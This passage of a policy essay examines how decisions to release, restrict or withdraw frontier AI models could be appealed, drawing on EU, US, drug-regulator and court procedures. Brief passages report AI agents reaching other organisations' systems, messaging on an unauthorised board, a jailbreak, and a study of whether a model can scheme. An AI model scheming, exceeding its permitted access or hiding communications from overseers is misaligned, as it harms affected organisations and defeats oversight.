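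The order would not have helped Anthropic in June. The framework was not due until almost two months after Fable's release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the provision authorises mandatory licensing of new models, but Lutnick used export control law, which is a separate power. Kessler has since linked the order to export controls, telling the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer can still refuse the voluntary review, but it then risks an export order with little chance of overturning it.

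### Review of European Commission decisions

In the European Union, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its enforcement powers date from August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

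The provider can then challenge the decision in the General Court in Luxembourg within two months, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. In other cases, they can annul the Commission's decision but not replace it with their own, and they traditionally allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. The decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

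If the Commission had issued the June order, Anthropic would have seen the case against it before any fine and could have sued without relying on a long-shot legal claim. But it might have waited more than a year for a judgment, so its best hope would have been a quick court order suspending the decision.

People to whom a decision is not addressed have much less recourse. Under the EU treaties, they generally have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would rarely qualify. The researcher also could not easily sue the Commission for leaving the model on the market, because there would be no decision to annul.

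The AI Act gives outsiders two ways to start an inquiry. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has broken the Act. The hospital group could use this if the provider had hidden a known danger, but probably not to get a withdrawn model back, since withdrawing a model is not normally a breach. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate. The panel can't overturn a release, and it has no role in deciding whether a withdrawal went too far.

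### State laws and the White House Accord

US states have mostly legislated what developers must publish and report. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and says that they share requirements and could form the basis of a federal law. Duties like these can expose a bad decision, but a developer can publish its safety framework, follow it and report its incidents on time, and still release a model that many experts think it should have held back.

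As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. That would have made it harder for the injured person to win a lawsuit, the one existing route. A right to appeal against the certificate would only partly have helped, because the certifier would have judged whether a developer met a standard, but the developer would still have chosen when to release.

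Colorado's new law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, requires businesses to offer an explanation and an appeal when an automated system contributes to an adverse decision about, for example, a loan or a job. A court order had put enforcement on hold, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*. If the law takes effect, people could appeal against a mortgage refusal that a model contributed to, but they could not appeal against the release of that model, even if the model endangered their water supply.

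In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All three are checks that companies arrange themselves, and the accord is voluntary. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reports that the signatories have not made clear how they will carry it out. An outsider who thinks a signatory has violated the accord can complain publicly but can't enforce it in court.

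### Proposals for a federal system

De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release. She wants the government to specify which models are covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, what a developer can do if it disagrees, and what the public will be told.

Her answer to the fourth is the clearest call for an appeal in this debate. She says the developer should receive the decision with a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. It should also have a specified way to end the restriction and a right to appeal "to another government authority". She calls these minimum rights that regulated companies have in every other field, including export controls. This overstates the rights under export controls, where the appeal goes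 to the head of the same bureau.

She also wants every review to end in one of five outcomes:

- proceed
- proceed with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay while the government gets more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

If the time runs out, the developer may release the model. This default protects a developer from an agency that stalls, but it also means a model could reach the public because the reviewers were short of staff. A fixed list of outcomes would make appeals much easier, because everyone would know what the government had decided. In the GPT-5.6 case, it was not clear whether the government had made a decision.

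Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, two days before it received the June order. The plan offers lawmakers options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could act on four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It might also have to ask a court for any remedy except temporary emergency measures, which would lapse unless the court upheld them. Developers could challenge remedies through "an expedited judicial review process".

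Under those rules, the government could not have recalled Fable based on the Amazon report alone, because none of the four violations had obviously occurred. The rules would protect developers well. But if a qualified evaluator approved a model and outside researchers found a serious mistake in the evaluation, the researchers would have nobody to appeal to, and the agency would have trouble acting on their findings.

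OpenAI's plan leaves the release decision with the developer. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A developer has little need to appeal against a recommendation. Everyone else could use the evaluation's findings and the developer's published response to criticise a bad release, but these would not make it easier to reverse.

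*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's plan provision by provision and identifies a smaller kind of dispute that also needs an adjudicator, over what developers redact from their public reports. Under the plan, developers could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, and they would decide what counts. Khan recommends filing an unredacted version with a regulator and naming an adjudicator for contested redactions. This would be a modest but useful job for an independent reviewer, because people cannot argue that a decision was wrong if the developer has redacted the reasons for it.

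Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. According to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, the bill relies on licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the developers pay. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton worries that this leaves the decision open to political pressure and that no one has to judge before release whether a model should be blocked. He wants a mandatory review whose decisions are time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

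A proposal in War on the Rocks would give companies the most protection against a mistaken restriction. It would create a new agency by statute, which could keep a restriction in place only with an independently validated finding and a written determination. The government would bear the burden of proof, orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and courts would review the result.

### The FINRA model

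On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models for up to 30 days of testing before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

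Nguyen and colleagues list five unresolved problems with the idea: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They do not list appeals, although FINRA has an elaborate appeals system that the new body could copy. When FINRA accuses a broker of misconduct, a hearing panel decides the case, and the decision can then go through four further stages of review.

| Stage | Who can start it | Time limit | Powers |
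|---|---|---|---|
| National Adjudicatory Council | The accused broker or FINRA's enforcement staff; any council member can also call up the case | 25 days for the two sides, 45 days for the council | Uphold, change or reverse the decision, raise or lower the penalty, or send the case back |
| FINRA's board | Any board member | The next board meeting at least 15 days after the board gets the council's proposed decision | Much the same as the council's |
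| SEC | A person the decision harms, or the SEC itself | 30 days for the person harmed | Uphold the decision, set it aside, reduce the penalty or send the case back |
| Federal court of appeals | A person harmed by the SEC's order | 60 days | Uphold, change or set aside the order |

The council's power to call up cases is the most interesting part for AI. Suppose a panel gives a dishonest broker a small fine. The broker is relieved and the enforcement staff have won, so neither appeals. The broker's customers can't appeal because they are not parties. But a council member can call up the case, and the council can increase the fine.

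An AI standards body would often face the same problem. If it let a developer release a model with weak safeguards, both would have reasons not to reopen the decision. Anthropic and Commerce, for instance, settled without a ruling on the June order. A council with access to the confidential file could examine such a case without waiting for either side to complain. But it would still need to notice the case, and it would belong to the same organisation as the panel it was checking, so the SEC's role matters too.

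FINRA's disciplinary cases are also an imperfect comparison, because they are about punishing past misconduct. An application for FINRA membership is closer to a model review. A firm that FINRA refuses has 25 days to ask the council to review the decision. A member of the public who objects to an approval has no such right. Under the same rules for AI, only developers could appeal, and only against refusals.

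In an open letter in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries called for a body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious safety incidents, according to Infostart. They also wanted advanced models to be isolated from outside networks at first and placed under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes. Neither the standards nor the register would be a way to appeal a decision, but the register would give a later reviewer incidents to compare.

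### Reasons not to add another body

A second review takes time, and the delay can do harm because attackers can use the model if it stays available and defenders lose it if it stays offline. Sexton notes that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A panel that needed six months might rule on a model that was no longer in use. This is a good reason for short deadlines and interim measures, but a weaker reason to reject review altogether, since the first decision also takes time when it has no deadline. Commerce's informal reconsideration of its own order took 18 days.

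Secrecy is harder to deal with. A panel could not judge a jailbreak properly without seeing it, and every extra person who sees it might leak it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. They suggest agreeing in advance on separate levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory and classified details of capabilities. Courts already have a cruder method for export cases, in which the government can give classified evidence to the judge alone. The judge then has to test the evidence without help from the other side, who are best able to find mistakes in it. This is a particular problem when the dispute is about software. A panel with its own security-cleared technical staff would do better, but it would have to compete with the laboratories and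 the government for a small group of experts.

A new panel might also duplicate the work of existing bodies. CAISI tests models, the National Security Agency decides which ones are covered, and Commerce can restrict them. The European Commission has its own powers. A developer could win before the panel and still face an export order. The panel would need authority over the agency whose decision it was reviewing, which only Congress could grant. Without that authority, the panel could only give advice, which Commerce could ignore.

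Those who favour courts can argue that courts are already independent and have the power to stop the government. Congress could repeal section 4821's exemption for orders that shut down AI models, or require notice and review in the D.C. Circuit, as it did in one of the supply-chain statutes. For government restrictions, that seems better than creating a new panel. Judges would still struggle with the technical evidence, but they could require the agency to explain its decision and address contrary evidence, such as Anthropic's tests of other models.

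Ordinary judicial review would be much less useful for challenging decisions by companies. The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, so it can't be used to challenge OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or to keep another model on sale. A customer can sue over a broken contract, and an injured person can sue for damages, but neither suit lets a judge decide, before anyone is hurt, whether the company was right to release the model.

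### Who still has nowhere to go

Most of these routes and proposals protect a developer from a government that restricts too much. Customers have weaker protection of this kind, and none when the developer makes the decision. People who bear the risk of a release have the least protection. The water utility in the invented case can ask a regulator to act, wait for a scientific panel to raise an alert, or sue after the damage, but it can't require anyone independent to reconsider the release.

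Incident decisions get even less attention. The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the bills De Mooy mentions, would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents reported to it. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident to a US agency. Its definition covers loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or physically injured, so an agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal without hurting anyone might not count. Even if it did, the report would go to the US agency, and the Australian government would still depend on that agency or OpenAI to tell it.

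## Preparing a decision for review: reasons, applicants and deadlines

A panel can't review a decision until it knows what the decision was, who made it and when, which rule they applied, what evidence they had, who disagreed, and why they went ahead. Developers don't reliably publish even basic information about their systems. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers are inconsistent in using model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

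### How a missing item blocks a review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed an incomplete record. Each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on this argument when it deployed the model or had written it only as research. They did not know how strict to be, because a research paper can leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a release decision, and they chose the stricter standard.

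The safety case did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also had to guess whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. When reviewers have to guess like this, a developer can dismiss any critical finding by saying that they assessed the wrong system. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A panel should do this as soon as it gets the file, before spending weeks on the merits.

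The review worked better where Google DeepMind had stated a premise, because the two sides then had something specific to argue about. The company claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do it. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Google DeepMind could reply that an accident at another company doesn't show what a saboteur could do at Google.

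If a decision is undated, a panel can't separate what the company knew at the time from what it learned later, which matters a lot when judging the invented company's four-day silence. If nobody owns the decision, each party can say that another made it, as with GPT-5.6. Without a stated rule, an applicant can't show that the company departed from one. A panel that never sees the dissent may spend most of its time rediscovering an objection that an employee raised months earlier.

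### A model record

Medicines regulators already write records of this kind. When EU countries have authorised the same medicine on different terms, they can refer the matter to a committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 30 referral procedures*, the committee's opinion includes the vote, the scientific grounds, any restrictions, the conditions for lifting a suspension, and the views of members who disagreed. EMA publishes a summary the next working day and the full opinion after the European Commission makes the final decision.

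A record for a model release could fit on a page. The one below is for the model's original release in the invented case, six weeks before the company withdrew it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | We will sell access to the model, with tools switched on, to business customers. We will keep the weights private. |
| Date and owner | The chief executive decided on 27 February. Sales start on 2 March. |
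| Rule applied | Our safety framework allows release only if we are 95 percent confident that the model breaks into a realistic industrial control system in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. |
| Evidence | Our testers made 30 attempts on a replica of a water utility's control system, using the release version and the tools customers will have. The model failed every time. |
| Dissent | The head of cyber testing objected that 30 failures can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10 percent. She asked for 100 attempts. |
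| Reasons | Another 70 attempts would take three weeks. We monitor customers' use and can switch the model off within an hour. |
| Earlier decisions | We released our previous model after 60 failures in 60 attempts. We accept fewer this time because our monitoring has improved. |
| When we will reconsider | After any confirmed break-in or any outside test above 5 percent, and on 1 June in any case. |
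| Withheld from the public | The attack prompts and the replica's network plan. A panel's cleared reviewers may see both. |

The record shows why this company's decision was questionable. A model with a true success rate of 9.5 percent would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20, so 30 failures can't rule out a rate that high. Sixty failures would lower the limit to 4.9 percent, just inside the company's rule. The researchers who think the company should not have released the model could therefore argue that it broke its own rule and departed from precedent. The company would have to defend its claim that monitoring makes up for the missing tests.

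A company that expects outsiders to read its records may write them defensively, and its employees may stop putting objections in writing. The panel could reduce the first problem by requiring the company to give a sealed copy to a third party before the decision takes effect, so that nobody can improve the reasons afterwards. The second problem is harder to fix. Removing dissenters' names from the copy that managers circulate would help, but in a small team everyone will know who objected.

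### Who should be able to apply

Only the companies concerned can use the drug regulators' procedures described below. A panel for frontier AI would need to consider allowing a wider group to apply, because the people at risk often have no relationship with the developer.

| Applicant | Reason to grant standing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It bears the direct cost of a government restriction and knows the model best | It may appeal to delay a justified restriction |
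| Government agency | It can contest a dangerous release on the public's behalf | It may use the panel to get around limits that the legislature set on its powers |
| Safety staff | They see the evidence before anyone outside does | Their employer may retaliate, or they may take routine disagreements outside |
| Outside evaluators | They can explain what the tests did and didn't measure | Developers may stop hiring evaluators who appeal |
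| Customers | They know what depends on the model | They may care about getting it back more than about whether it is safe |
| Affected third parties | They bear the harm and never agreed to the risk | There may be millions of them, and many will be hard to identify |

Competitors are likely to make tactical requests. They may also be customers, investors or evaluators. Amazon, for example, reported the jailbreak of Fable, invests in Anthropic and sells its own models. Under EMA's *Procedural Advice on the Re-examination of CHMP Opinions* (2009), which the agency now marks as obsolete, a re-examination request from one of several companies in a referral delayed the final opinion for all of them. An AI company could use the same rule to delay a rival's release while paying only for some lawyers' time.

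US drug law has a partial remedy. Makers of brand-name drugs used to file petitions with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that raised safety concerns about generic rivals just before approval. In 2007 Congress barred the agency from delaying a generic because of such a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must also disclose who is paying them. An AI panel could copy both rules, and could require a commercial applicant to put up money to cover a rival's losses if a hold turns out to be unjustified. It shouldn't reject a competitor's request merely because of the motive, since a serious flaw is just as dangerous whoever reports it, and the competitor's engineers may be among the few people able to find it.

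Safety staff, by contrast, may have good evidence but be afraid to use it. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This would not clearly protect an employee who thinks that 30 tests were too few. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a better model for ordinary professional disagreement. Its employees can file a "differing professional opinion", and a small panel then examines it, including someone from a list the employee proposed. A panel reviewing AI decisions could go further by letting staff send evidence confidentially and then opening the case in its own name. But if only three people had seen a test result, the employer could probably guess who had sent it.

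Third parties should be able to apply without proving past harm, because the main purpose of review is to prevent harm. The water utility could qualify by showing a plausible route from the model to its control system. People who drink its water could apply through the utility, a local authority or a consumer group, which would keep the number of requests manageable. Outside researchers could qualify by identifying a specific error in the evidence, even if they had nothing at stake. No third party could apply for review of a decision that nobody outside the company knew about.

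### Evidence the applicant can't see

The hospital group in the invented case wants to know why it lost the model, but the best evidence is a working method for breaking into a water utility. The company can't simply hand that over, but it could give the hospital group redacted reasons, stating that the model broke into the replica once in 40 attempts and reached a real network, and that the company is withholding the prompts. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

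Redacted reasons may be enough for the hospital group, because it doesn't need to see the prompts to argue that its scheduling system can run without the tools the model used in the attack. The researchers who think the security firm gave the model too many hints need more, because they can't make that argument without seeing the hints.

Security-cleared reviewers on the panel's staff could look at the hints and rerun the test, but nobody with access to the secret evidence would argue the researchers' side. In some national security cases, British courts and tribunals use special advocates, who are cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the person who can't. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled, in a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, that the person must still learn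 enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

The system is weak in technical disputes. For example, a lawyer might miss a hint that gave away the replica's password, even if the researchers would have spotted it. An AI panel should therefore pair the advocate with a cleared engineer and let the applicant submit detailed questions before the advocate sees the file. The researchers could ask whether the model received a network plan, how many people wrote the prompts, and whether the firm reported every attempt or only the last 20. The advocate could then seek answers without telling the researchers what was in the prompts.

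The same arrangement would protect a developer's trade secrets from a competitor. The competitor's advocate and engineer could examine the developer's monitoring system, but the competitor's own staff would get only the redacted ruling.

### Timetables for medicines and nuclear power

| Procedure | Who can start it | Time limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examination at EMA | The company applying for or holding the authorisation | 15 days to give notice and 60 to send detailed grounds, both from receipt of the opinion; then 60 days to decide | The same committee, led by new rapporteurs |
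| Formal dispute resolution at the FDA | The company developing or selling the product | A response within 30 days of the request | A more senior FDA official |
| Enforcement petition to the NRC | Anyone | A "reasonable time" in the rules; a target of about 120 days for a proposed decision in staff guidance | A senior NRC official |

At EMA, a company that uses all its time gets a final opinion about four months after the first one. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets the limits for referrals. If the company misses either of its deadlines, the first opinion becomes final. The committee replaces its rapporteurs, the members who lead the assessment, and the new ones circulate a report around day 30. Other members comment by day 40, and the committee votes by day 60. The company can ask for advice from an outside group of scientists. For veterinary medicines, *Procedures for Marketing Authorisations*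 allows 90 days for the re-examination itself. The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). However, EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

EMA's committee looks only at the points the company raises and accepts no new data. This keeps the procedure short and stops a company from holding back evidence for a second attempt. Excluding new data would work badly for frontier AI, because a better test may appear a week after the decision. An AI panel could judge the first decision on the evidence available at the time, and then say separately whether new evidence justifies a different one. A company that had acted reasonably could then put its model back on sale without having to admit a mistake.

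The FDA's procedure is faster. It covers scientific and medical disputes between companies and the agency's drug and biologics centres (FDA, *Formal Dispute Resolution*, 2019). A company can, for example, appeal against a halt to a clinical trial or a deficiency that the agency cited when it declined to approve a drug (FDA, *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*). The 30-day deadline is somewhat flexible. *Industry Conflicts with FDA*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency has to meet the deadline in 90 percent of cases for most types of product. A RAPS article on an earlier draft of the guidance adds that the agency can send an interim reply saying it needs more time, and that a meeting of outside advisers can take a long time to arrange.

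The appeals rarely succeed. By RAPS's count, the FDA accepted 81 percent of them for review, but between the 2011 and 2014 financial years it granted only 5 and denied 55. Companies may have appealed mostly in weak cases, but the officials who decide belong to the agency that made the first decision. In the biologics centre, FDA's *SOPP 8005* assigns appeals to an office director, the centre's director or one of their deputies. Neither the FDA nor EMA therefore offers a second review by an independent body.

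The NRC's petition is the only one of the three that the water utility could have used, if the danger had come from a reactor instead of a model. Under section 2.206 of the commission's rules, anyone can ask it to change, suspend or revoke a licence. An official must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The five-member commission can review that answer on its own initiative within 25 days, but the petitioner can't ask it to. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, so some details may have changed. The petition is open to outsiders, but its slow timetable and the commission's filter for deciding which petitions to take up would be serious drawbacks for AI.

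### Thirty days, or 48 hours

A panel for frontier AI could aim for a ruling within 30 days. Suppose the hospital group contests the withdrawal of its model:

- **Day 0:** The hospital group files a short request naming the decision, its objections and the order it wants.
- **Day 2:** The company hands over its decision record and preserves its logs. The panel orders any interim measure.
- **Day 5:** The panel decides whether to hear the case. If it does, the special advocate gets the secret evidence and the hospital group's questions.
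- **Days 6 to 16:** The panel's technical staff examine the tests and run their own.
- **Day 18:** Both sides get the staff report, with redactions for the hospital group.
- **Day 23:** Both sides reply in writing.
- **Day 25:** The panel holds a one-day hearing.
- **Day 30:** The panel gives its ruling, its reasons and any dissents, and publishes a redacted version.

The staff would have ten days for testing, so they would need to choose the right test. The security firm succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts and the company in 1 of 40. If the model's true success rate had been the same in both tests, the security firm would have got at least six of the seven successes only about 4 times in 1,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and repeating either test would probably add little. The staff could instead run 40 attempts with the security firm's hints and 40 without, keeping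 everything else the same.

Thirty days is tight. Barrett and colleagues' review took about four person-months, which six people working full time could match in roughly three weeks. But the review covered only one round of criticism, with almost no reply from the developer. A panel could meet the deadline on a narrow question, such as whether the hints explain the difference, but probably not on whether a whole safety case holds up. To keep the company from winning by stalling, the panel should go ahead without the company's record if it is late, and could assume that the missing evidence would not have helped the company.

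Some requests can't wait for the full ruling, so a 48-hour track would decide only what happens until then. Two panel members and an engineer would always be on call. Within two hours of a request they would order both sides to preserve evidence, and within 12 they would have the existing record and the other side's reply. They would question both sides' engineers by the end of the first day and issue an order with a page of reasons by the end of the second. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the full panel renewed it. The on-call team should not decide who was right, because the full panel would find it hard to abandon an opinion based on two days' evidence.

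### What happens in the meantime

Before granting a preliminary injunction, US courts consider whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect the other side, and whether the order is in the public interest. These questions suit AI disputes fairly well, although the answers depend on how the developer is releasing the model.

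Holding back an unreleased model mostly hurts the developer, which loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. People who would have benefited from the model lose out too. These losses grow each day, but the panel can stop them by lifting the hold. A hold on release doesn't remove all the risk, because the developer may still be using the model internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face's systems from internal tests. If the dispute is about what a model might do inside the company, the panel would have to restrict internal use as well.

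**Suspending a hosted model.** A suspension disrupts existing customers at once, while leaving the model online exposes people to whatever harm it might cause. Before choosing, a panel should look for an intermediate option, such as restoring the hospital group's access with network tools switched off, or limiting the model to customers whose identity the company has checked. When an official thinks the danger is immediate, the suspension should come before the review. Similarly, EU medicines law lets a country urgently suspend a medicine on its own territory, but the country must give the Commission and EMA its reasons by the next working day. The suspension can stay in force until the Commission's final decision.

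Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken publication harms the public indefinitely. A hold delays the developer, researchers who want to study the model, and small firms that can't afford to rent one by a month. A panel should therefore be more willing to put a hold on publishing weights than to suspend a hosted model. To get a hold, an applicant should only have to show a credible risk of serious harm, not that it will probably win the review.

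The strongest argument against this is that a competitor could keep an open model off the market by filing repeated alarming requests. To prevent that, the panel could allow only one hold per model unless someone produces new evidence, and could make the hold expire automatically on day 30. It would then need enough staff to finish its review before the hold expires.

### Why incident response should not wait

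Containment and notification should go ahead without waiting for a panel. If an agent has got into someone else's network, even 48 hours is too long to leave it there while people argue about whether to stop it. A mistaken shutdown interrupts service for some hours, but the company can reverse it, and the 48-hour track can cover a customer who can't manage without the model.

Containment can destroy evidence, however. A company that finds its agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised board should stop them from using it and copy its contents before wiping it. Investigators will need the messages to work out what happened, and a panel to judge whether the company reacted quickly enough.

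A company that is still checking the facts can send a provisional warning first. Similarly, European data protection law generally requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but lets it send further details in stages. On the first day, the invented company could have told the utility that the company's model might have entered the utility's network, at what time and from which addresses, and that it was still investigating. As in the Medicare case, a later review can't make up for the time the affected organisation lost.

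A panel can do more about the decision to restart the tests or put the model back on sale. Once the company has contained the incident and warned the people affected, it has time to write a proper record before it resumes. In that record, the company should explain what went wrong, what it has changed and how it knows the change works. If the utility or an employee disagrees, the panel can delay the restart while it checks.

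## How courts, arbitrators and regulators choose which appeals to hear

In the 30-day timetable above, the panel has until day 5 to decide whether to hear the hospital group's case. Appeal courts, the US nuclear regulator and Meta's Oversight Board all have long experience of making such choices. Most give priority to cases of wider importance, but they differ a lot in what they will do about a serious mistake that raises no wider question.

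### Supreme courts

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases. In the term that began in October 2023, it received 4,223 new cases and heard argument in 69. The losing party petitions for a writ of certiorari, an order that brings the case up from the lower court, and the Court takes the case if four of the nine justices want to hear it. Under the Court's Rule 10 they need "compelling reasons". The rule lists examples, which don't bind the justices:

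- A federal appeals court has decided an important matter differently from another federal appeals court, or an important federal question differently from a state's highest court.
- A state's highest court has decided an important federal question differently from another state's highest court or a federal appeals court.
- Either type of court has decided an important federal question that the Supreme Court should settle but hasn't, or has contradicted the Supreme Court's own decisions on one.
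- A federal appeals court has strayed so far from normal procedure, or tolerated a lower court doing so, that the Supreme Court needs to step in.

A conflict between courts therefore justifies review only if the question is also important. Under the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Jurisdiction on Writ of Certiorari*, the Court "rarely" takes a case to correct wrong factual findings or the misapplication of a correctly stated legal rule.

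Suppose one appeals court holds that access to a model over the internet is an export and another holds that it isn't. Developers would face different rules in different parts of the country, so the Supreme Court would have good reason to take the case. But if both courts state the law the same way and one of them misreads the evidence about a jailbreak, the justices would probably refuse the case, even if they thought the result was wrong. They seldom explain a refusal, and refusing doesn't mean they agree with the lower court.

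The justices sometimes take a case about facts anyway. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court voted five to four to overturn the murder conviction of Curtis Kyles, who was on death row in Louisiana. The state had failed to disclose evidence that could have helped him. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, couldn't see why the Court had singled out this case, since it does not generally check death sentences for factual mistakes. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that justice occasionally requires busy judges to review the facts in detail, even if no new rule of law results. Rule 10 doesn't settle their disagreement, because it doesn't mention how badly an error would hurt someone but leaves the justices free to consider that.

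Oregon's highest court has a rule closer to Stevens's view. According to *Petition for Review in Supreme Court*, the court's judges consider whether many people are affected and whether the consequences matter to the public "even if the issue may not arise often". Under that rule, a danger that might occur only once could still count as important.

The UK Supreme Court applies a shorter test. A panel of justices gives permission when a case raises "an arguable point of law of general public importance" that the court ought to consider at that time. The last condition allows the panel to refuse a good point, for example because the facts of the case would make it hard to reach. A complaint that the trial judge believed the wrong witness does not raise a point of law, so it fails the test however much money or suffering is at stake.

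A dispute between two companies can qualify for appeal if other people use the same contract wording. The UK Supreme Court's *Great Asia Maritime Limited (Respondent) v Orion Shipping and Trading LLC (Appellant)* (2026) concerned one clause in a ship sale contract. The contract used the Norwegian Saleform, which has long been the most common standard form for selling second-hand ships, so many other buyers and sellers needed to know what the clause meant.

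German judges have less freedom to refuse appeals. Under section 543 of the Code of Civil Procedure, they must allow a further appeal on points of law if the case has fundamental significance, or if the development of the law or the uniformity of court decisions requires a ruling. The appeal court that decided the case can give permission, and the Federal Court of Justice must then hear the appeal. If the appeal court refuses, the losing party can complain to the Federal Court of Justice, though generally only when more than a set sum is at stake.

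The Federal Court explained these grounds in a March 2003 decision. A case has fundamental significance if it raises an unsettled legal question that could come up in an indefinite number of other cases, or if its other effects on the public are serious enough to need the court's attention. An ordinary mistake does not qualify, even if it is obvious, but the court will step in to protect uniformity if the mistake is likely to recur, if other courts are likely to copy it, or if the lower court violated a basic procedural right, such as the right to be heard.

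The risk that other companies will copy a mistake is a useful addition to the departure ground. If a company withdrew a model because of a badly designed test, and three other companies were about to adopt the same test, a panel could treat the mistake as affecting more than that company without waiting for the others to repeat it.

### Second appeals in England

England's Civil Procedure Rules have one test for a first appeal and a stricter one for a second. For a first appeal, rule 52.6 requires a real prospect of success or some other compelling reason. If a judge has already decided one appeal, rule 52.7 applies, and the Court of Appeal will hear another only if:

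- the appeal has a real prospect of success and raises an important point of principle or practice; or
- there is some other compelling reason to hear it.

An applicant who is probably right about an unimportant point would therefore get a first appeal but normally not a second.

In *Uphill v BRB (Residuary) Ltd* (2005) the Court of Appeal interpreted both parts of the test narrowly. An important point must be one the courts have not yet settled, so misapplying a settled principle does not count. To show a compelling reason, an applicant usually needs a very high chance of success, for example because the judge ignored a binding decision of a higher court. A lower chance may be enough if the first appeal was unfair.

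In *PR (Sri Lanka)*, a group of asylum cases from 2011, the Court of Appeal considered whether the severity of harm could justify a second appeal. The applicants said they would be in danger if the government sent them home. The court held that the reason for a second appeal must be legally compelling, although extreme consequences may exceptionally add weight to a legal argument.

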